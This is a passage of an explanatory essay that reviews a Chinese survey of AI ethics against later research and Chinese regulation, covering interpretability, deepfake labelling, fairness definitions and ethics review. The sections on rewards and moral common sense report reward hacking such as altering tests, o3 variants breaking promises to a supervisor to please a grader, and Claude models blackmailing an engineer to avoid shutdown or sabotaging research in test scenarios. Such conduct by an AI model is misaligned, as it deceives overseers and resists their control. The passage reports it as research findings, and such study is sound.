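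They can also switch features off. When a Qwen model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, the team found that a feature for Chinese text was highly active. Suppressing it removed the Chinese and kept the English answer. This gives better evidence of a cause than a stand-in that only matches the model's outputs. But it is a single case study, and an autoencoder also only approximates the original model, so Rudin's objection still partly applies.

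The review's criticism of open tools is therefore out of date, at least for language models. However, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Qwen-Scope covers only one position in each layer, while Google's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 cover four. Qwen-Scope's training data are also proprietary, so outsiders can use the autoencoders but can't fully reproduce them.

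Researchers disagree about how much such tools explain. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, which had originally aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of networks. Anthropic wants results sooner partly because its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems.

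Cammarata, who works at the start-up Goodfire, is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The essay's working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, without using a second network to untangle them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata's technical results on modern language models were still to come in October. For now, a lender that owes its customers reliable reasons should not let a large language model make the decision.

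### Records of models and images

Wu and colleagues discuss provenance, a record of where something came from, for both models and images. A model's record would list its training data, code, settings and later changes. After a crash, an investigator could use it to check whether a driving system had ever been trained on pictures of road sweepers. An image's record would identify the camera or program that produced it and any later edits.

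Wu, Huang and Gong found little research on provenance for AI models. Their example is LAMP, a system that researchers from Nanjing University and Purdue University presented in 2017. It calculates how much each input affects a result. If a score is 10 times one input plus 0.1 times another, a system that only traces dependencies will list both inputs. LAMP calculates the derivatives, 10 and 0.1, so an engineer debugging a strange score knows which input to check first. But an investigator would also need to know who supplied the data and who changed the model.

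For images, the review mainly covers deepfakes, which are fake but realistic pictures or videos, often of real people. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation tried to build a detector that would also work on images from unfamiliar generators. They blurred training images or added noise so that the detector could not rely on tiny flaws typical of one generator. Wu and colleagues doubt that detection alone will be enough, because forgers can always design better algorithms to fool known detectors. This is plausible, since a generative adversarial network already trains its generator to fool a detector, and a forger with a copy of a new detector can train against it too.

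Wu and colleagues want reliable records of where original images came from, possibly on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers so that old entries are hard to alter. A camera could register a digital fingerprint of each photograph. The ledger would show whether anyone had later changed the entry, but not whether the picture was genuine when registered. It also wouldn't help verify the billions of genuine pictures that nobody registers.

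China took nearly the opposite approach. Its rules require labels on synthetic content rather than certificates for genuine content, and they don't require a blockchain. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the rules in March 2025. The rules took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard.

Visible labels are notices that people can perceive, such as text on an image or at the start of a video. For audio, the standard allows a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Hidden labels go into a file's metadata, the information stored along with the content. They mark the content as synthetic and include the provider's name or code and a reference number.

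Online platforms must check uploads for hidden labels. If they find one, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares the content synthetic, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Detection is thus a backup for origin records, which is close to the combination the review recommended.

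The rules forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, but labels are easy to remove. Cropping can cut off a visible label, and a screenshot creates a new file without the old metadata. Platforms can lose the metadata too. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with origin data in its metadata to eight platforms, mostly American, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real.

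The Chinese rules also encourage watermarks, which are faint patterns in the content itself. These can survive a screenshot, but Xuandong Zhao and colleagues showed that an attacker can add noise to an image and have a generative model restore it without the watermark. The attack removed 93–99% of the watermarks made with one otherwise resilient method.

Chinese regulators enforce the labelling rules. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration reported acting against more than 13,000 accounts and removing more than 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. The compliance rate can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how much unlabelled content remained. The system probably works best for honest users of large commercial services, since a forger can run an open model on a private computer and leave the labels out.

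### Definitions of fairness

The review lists several definitions of fairness, which would require different things of a lender:

| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | The model does not use protected attributes such as gender or ethnicity |
| Demographic parity | Each group has the same approval rate |
| Equalized odds | Approval rates are the same across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would not |
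| Equal opportunity | Approval rates are the same across groups among people who would repay |
| Individual fairness | Similar applicants get similar decisions |
| Counterfactual fairness | An applicant would get the same decision if they had belonged to another group, allowing for everything else that this would have changed |

Unawareness is the easiest to implement but often the least useful, because a postcode or a gap in employment can reveal much of what the lender left out. Individual fairness requires someone to decide which applicants are similar. Counterfactual fairness deals with indirect effects, such as gender affecting career breaks and therefore income, but it needs a causal model, which people may disagree about.

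Wu and colleagues warn that some definitions of fairness are incompatible. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 applicants, of whom 60 in A and 30 in B would repay. A lender with perfect predictions approves exactly those 90 people. This satisfies equalized odds, because the lender approves everyone who would repay and no one who wouldn't in either group, but it violates demographic parity, because the approval rates are 60% and 30%. To satisfy demographic parity with the same number of loans, the lender has to approve 45 people in each group. Even with perfect predictions, it then refuses 15 people in A who would repay and approves 15 in B who wouldn't.

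Better technology cannot remove the conflict between equalized odds and equal approval rates. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay. Let T be the approval rate among people who would repay and F the rate among people who would not. Under equalized odds, T and F are the same in both groups, so the gap between the groups' overall approval rates is (0.6 − 0.3) × (T − F). The gap disappears only if T equals F, which means that good borrowers are no more likely to get a loan than bad ones, as in a lottery.

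Which definition is fairer depends partly on why fewer people in B would repay. If past discrimination has kept their incomes low, equalized odds carries that disadvantage into lending. But demographic parity gives loans to 15 people in B who will default, which may leave them worse off.

Software can calculate these trade-offs, but a person still has to choose between them. IBM's AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit that the review describes, combines many fairness measures with algorithms for reducing bias. One algorithm changes how much each training record counts. If repayment were unrelated to group, A and B would each have 45 good borrowers, so the algorithm gives each good borrower in A a weight of 45/60 = 0.75 and each one in B a weight of 45/30 = 1.5. This pushes the model towards demographic parity, so an engineer who picks this algorithm is favouring that measure of fairness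 over others.

The review's Chinese example is a proposal by Paul Weng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University to build fairness into the rewards of AI systems that allocate resources. Suppose a system can give two users benefits of 10 and 0, or 4 each. The unequal split has the higher total, 10 to 8. If the worse-off user's benefit counts double, the equal split wins, 12 to 10.

Wu and colleagues found that the fairness conference now called ACM FAccT was little known in China. They date its launch to 2016, but it first met in New York in February 2018, after a series of workshops that began in 2014. Ali Akbar Septiandri and colleagues analysed papers from the 2018 to 2022 conferences and found that 84% studied only participants from Western countries. The figure covers the people studied, not the researchers, so it is only indirect evidence about Chinese participation in the conference.

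Chinese researchers have published fairness work elsewhere. Yufei Huang and Deyi Xiong of Tianjin University created CBBQ, a set of more than 100,000 questions that test Chinese language models for stereotypes in 14 categories. One category is household registration, the system that ties many Chinese people's access to public services to their official place of residence. Western tests are unlikely to include it. All ten publicly available models they tested showed strong bias in some categories.

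## Moral choices, engineering practice and enforcement

Designers can settle some moral questions before an AI system runs, such as which definition of fairness a lender should use, but not all of them. A self-driving car may meet a situation that nobody considered. Wu and colleagues therefore want ethical decision frameworks, which are methods for making AI systems take moral considerations into account in their decisions. These frameworks are one of their three "grand challenges" for AI governance. They also want engineers to build ethics into their normal work, and computer scientists to work with philosophers, lawyers and sociologists.

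### Learning values from choices

Moral values are hard to express in a formula, especially for dilemmas in which every option is bad. Wu and colleagues suggest that machines could learn from human examples instead. They cite the Moral Machine, a website where researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected about 40 million choices from visitors about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare.

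One way to learn from such data is to assume that people usually, but not always, choose the outcome they value more. Suppose 80% of people would save three pedestrians rather than one, which is odds of 4 to 1. If each of the two extra lives multiplies the odds by the same amount, that amount is 2, so the model predicts odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%, for saving two people rather than one. Researchers can add terms for other features, such as age or whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. Another MIT model in the review estimates individual values and group norms together, so researchers can use it to make a reasonable guess about someone who has answered only a few questions.

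Wu and colleagues warn that people's answers may differ from what they would do, since a website can't ensure that the choices are genuine. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan had already reported in 2016 that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but would rather ride in cars that protected them.

Accurate data on people's preferences would not settle what a car should do either. Visitors to the Moral Machine website tended to spare the young over the old, but in 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected distinctions by age.

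### Rewards and loopholes

Designers can also express values as rewards. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical score and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Wu and colleagues warn of reward hacking, where a system gets a high score through a loophole. For example, a coding model rewarded when its programs pass a set of tests might learn to alter the tests.

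Wu, Huang and Gong attribute reward hacking to "a malicious agent", but it doesn't require malice, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well. They also thought deep reinforcement learning was far from ready for uses other than games. AI companies now use it to train their leading language models, so reward hacking has become a practical problem.

A related problem is reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward. This is hard to detect while the grader rewards what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's preferences from the developers'. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two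 copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Late in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. In an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

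The trend was stronger on some tasks than others, and the versions of o3 tested were not the ones OpenAI released. But reward hacking also seems to affect a model's behaviour more broadly. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

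### Moral common sense

Wu and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked the cognitive ability to perceive the moral context of a complicated dilemma and resolve it with common sense. This is out of date for language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. In a typical transcript where the model blackmailed the engineer, it recognised the moral problem, writing that this "could be considered blackmail", but did it anyway.

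Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations only reduced this to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

The most efficient training data were conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice. They brought the rate down to about 1% with 3 million tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a word), whereas examples resembling the tests needed about 85 million. The quality of the advice was crucial, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles.

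These results support the hope expressed in the review that machines can learn moral reasoning from examples, but only in a few invented situations. They are also weak evidence about cars, because a car has to work out from its sensors who is on the road, while a language model receives the facts of a dilemma in words. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking.

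### Building ethics into engineering

Wu and colleagues want engineers to turn ethical principles into software specifications and check them throughout a system's life. For a lending model, the process would look like this:

1. **Define the task.** The lender decides what the model is for and which ethical requirements it must meet.
2. **Prepare the data.** Engineers remove corrupted records and reduce bias.
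3. **Design and train the model.** They choose a structure and train it to meet the specifications.
4. **Test and verify.** They check fairness, robustness, transparency and accuracy. If the model fails, they redesign it, recheck the data and retrain it.
5. **Deploy and monitor.** They watch the running system, and a violation can send them back to the beginning.

This is sensible for a model with a single task. In August 2026, China's science ministry published an ethics guideline for research on AI in medical imaging that contains some requirements of this kind. According to 刘 (2026), in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, developers should check that results hold across different devices, hospitals and groups of patients. An engineer can test that, but someone still has to choose a number for the requirement that sensitivity reach a "suitable" standard.

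The first step is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, whose developer may not know whether customers will use it to write poems or screen borrowers. Returning to training after a failed test is also riskier than the review suggests. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its blackmail test, and the blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the model still misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5 did. Engineers who repeatedly train against a test may raise the score without fixing the underlying fault, so they need other tests that they never use for training.

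Monitoring may reveal a failure without showing what to repair. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that its audits before release did not indicate misalignment as severe as what it later found. The company searched Claude Mythos 5's training for the origin of the model's biased reasoning, but could not identify a single root cause.

Wu, Huang and Gong also complained that major development platforms lacked built-in ethics tools. In December 2020, Amazon added SageMaker Clarify, which measures bias and explains predictions, and Microsoft later added similar tools to Azure. These tools cover only part of the review's list, which also includes formal verification and provenance.

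Wu and colleagues also expected technical standards to help. They mistakenly credit "SC 24" of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which deals with computer graphics and image processing, with starting a group on trustworthy AI in 2018. The AI committee is SC 42. In 2023 it published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

### Separate disciplines

*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (Zhu, 2022) gives some support to the review's criticism that Chinese scholars of AI ethics worked on separate tracks. Junhua Zhu of the University of Turku in Finland searched China's main academic database for "AI ethics" in leading social science journals from 2011 to 2020. The search returned 328 articles, 289 of them from 2020. Zhu removed irrelevant articles and coded the remaining 262 by issues discussed, solutions proposed and authors' affiliations.

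Privacy came up in 99 articles, equality in 95 and threats to human agency in 88. Only 37 discussed opaque algorithms, which get much more attention in the review. Of the 166 articles that proposed solutions, 73 proposed structural reforms such as ethics committees and audits, 69 legislation, 52 ethical principles, 39 technical solutions and only 23 international cooperation.

The authors came from 198 institutions, and 63% of the articles were from eastern China. Only seven of the 262 articles had an author with a background in the hard sciences. Zhu overstates this finding in concluding that computer scientists and engineers were missing from the debate, because the sample came from an index of social science journals, where engineers seldom publish. The sample would also have excluded Wu, Huang and Gong's review. The figure does suggest that few engineers were writing with social scientists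 in those journals, which is closer to what Wu and colleagues claimed.

Zhu acknowledges that the search missed essays on company websites and articles about AI "governance" that did not use the word "ethics", and that the database returned different results on different dates. The articles criticised foreign companies much more than Chinese ones. Google appeared as an example in 41 articles and Baidu in five. The articles contained very little about government surveillance. Zhu could not tell whether authors avoided these subjects or journals rejected them.

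China now has a national body for bringing the disciplines together, the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics. It held its founding meeting on 27 and 28 November 2026, with Mei Hong, a software engineer at Peking University, as its first president. Science and Technology Daily's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026) reports that one speaker, the scholar Jiang Xiaojuan, thought the field had consensus but lacked action, because ethical principles came without concrete measures.

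### From principles to compulsory review

The paper's five recommendations did not include making ethics review a legal duty, although Wu and colleagues expected regulations to follow as the technology improved. Chinese policy has since changed most on compulsory ethics review.

In September 2021 the expert committee behind the Governance Principles issued ethical norms with 18 provisions on managing, developing, supplying and using AI, but no penalties. In March 2022 the Communist Party and the State Council issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology, in which they told institutions doing ethically sensitive work in AI, medicine and the life sciences to set up ethics committees. General review measures that took effect in December 2023 required each committee to have at least seven members, including someone from outside the institution.

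MIIT and nine other departments adopted the 2026 Ethics Review Measures on 20 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, and announced them on 3 April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a guideline, but they impose duties. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a full unofficial translation.

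The Measures cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. The project leader must apply to the organisation's own ethics committee, which needs experts in AI, ethics and law. An organisation without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre. Reviewers consider six criteria, most of which resemble the review's five principles:

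| Criterion | What reviewers consider | Closest principle in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Whether the project has social value and its benefits justify its risks | None |
| Fairness and justice | Training data, bias, discrimination and exploitation by algorithms | Fairness |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Robustness, human control, monitoring and emergency plans | Safety and reliability |
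| Transparency and explainability | Disclosure of purpose, logic and risks | Transparency |
| Accountability and traceability | Logs covering data, algorithms and models; staff qualifications | Accountability |
| Privacy protection | Safeguards for collecting, storing and using data | Security and privacy |

These ideas were already common in 2019, so the resemblance doesn't show that the review influenced the rules. The most significant addition is the well-being criterion, which allows a committee to reject a project that works as specified but isn't worth the harm.

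A committee has 30 days to approve a project, require changes or reject it, and can take longer over complex cases. Government-appointed experts must also re-examine three kinds of project: systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can sway public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision systems in situations that put safety or health at risk. The experts have another 30 days to assess the committee's opinion. Committees must check these projects at least every six months, and other approved projects generally every year. They can suspend or stop a project if its risks change.

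The Measures also support some of the review's recommendations by encouraging ethics courses, research on auditing tools and the sharing of datasets for ethics reviews, but they do not create the open engineering platform that Wu and colleagues wanted. Beijing News's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026) reports that in August 2026 MIIT promised more research on deepfake detection, model security and value alignment.

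MIIT piloted the review system from 1 June to 30 November 2026. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) says the pilot would begin in regions that already had national pilot zones for AI. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, provincial authorities would nominate one or two cities each and carry out at least three expert re-examinations. The pilot was also meant to produce more than five standards and a database of ethical risk cases, which could supply the well-defined moral scenarios that Wu, Huang and Gong called for. MIIT confirmed in August that work was under way in several cities. It does not seem to have published any results by 5 December, five days after the pilot ended.

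### Who enforces the rules

The committees' independence is doubtful. An organisation must let its committee work independently, but it also provides the committee's staff, offices and money. An applicant who disagrees with a decision appeals to the body that made it. Service centres are less connected to the project, and the Measures bar them from re-examining a project they have reviewed.

Competence is another problem, even in medicine, where ethics committees have existed for much longer. In *AI与伦理*, 张 (2026) quotes the medical ethicist Liu Junrong, who considers these committees uneven in their ability to review research.

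MIIT leads the governance of AI ethics, while provincial authorities and other ministries supervise organisations in their own areas. Committees must register and send annual reports to the government, but the Measures don't require them to publish their decisions. The Measures set no fines of their own. They refer to penalties in other laws, such as those on data security and personal information, so the penalty for skipping a review depends on whether one of those laws applies. Systems that already need government registration or approval that includes ethical requirements may be exempt from expert re-examination. This exemption could cover many chatbots and recommendation systems, which regulators already oversee under separate rules.

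State use is the largest gap, because the Measures regulate research and development and set no specific limits on how the police may use a finished system. Ministries can also apply their own rules if these fit the "spirit" of the Measures. Police software is not explicitly exempt, and a committee could reject a tool as discriminatory if it were designed to identify an ethnic minority. However, CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the earlier draft, describes the reviews as a check that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A company committee with that task is unlikely to stop a police surveillance project.

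A national law could add penalties and clearer duties. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) presents local AI laws as trials for later safety regulation. A new law could still leave the police largely unaffected, as China's data rules do.

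### International cooperation

Wu and colleagues wrote that governments had taken "no multinational joint action" on AI ethics. However, the G20, which includes China, had endorsed non-binding AI principles in June 2019, three months before the journal received the manuscript. The claim is therefore defensible only if joint action means more than a declaration.

In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Negotiators struggled to agree on values. Zhu reports that Yi Zeng, a drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved, but others would not accept "harmony" or "a community with a shared future for mankind", a slogan of Chinese foreign policy. The final text refers instead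 to "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". It kept the related idea that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the environment.

Wu and colleagues used nearly the same slogan in their conclusion, hoping AI would help "construct a human community with a shared future". They presented this as a goal for everyone, but some governments evidently understood the slogan as a Chinese political programme.

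China, the United States and the European Union all signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, and the UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on AI proposed by the United States and China in 2024. None of these is binding. On 17 July 2026 MIIT and its partners released an international action plan on AI ethics in Shanghai. Xinhua's *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026) describes the plan as a call for other countries to act and coordinate their policies, not an agreement between countries.

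The Council of Europe went further with a legally binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. China did not take part in negotiating it. The convention covers public authorities, but countries that join need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.
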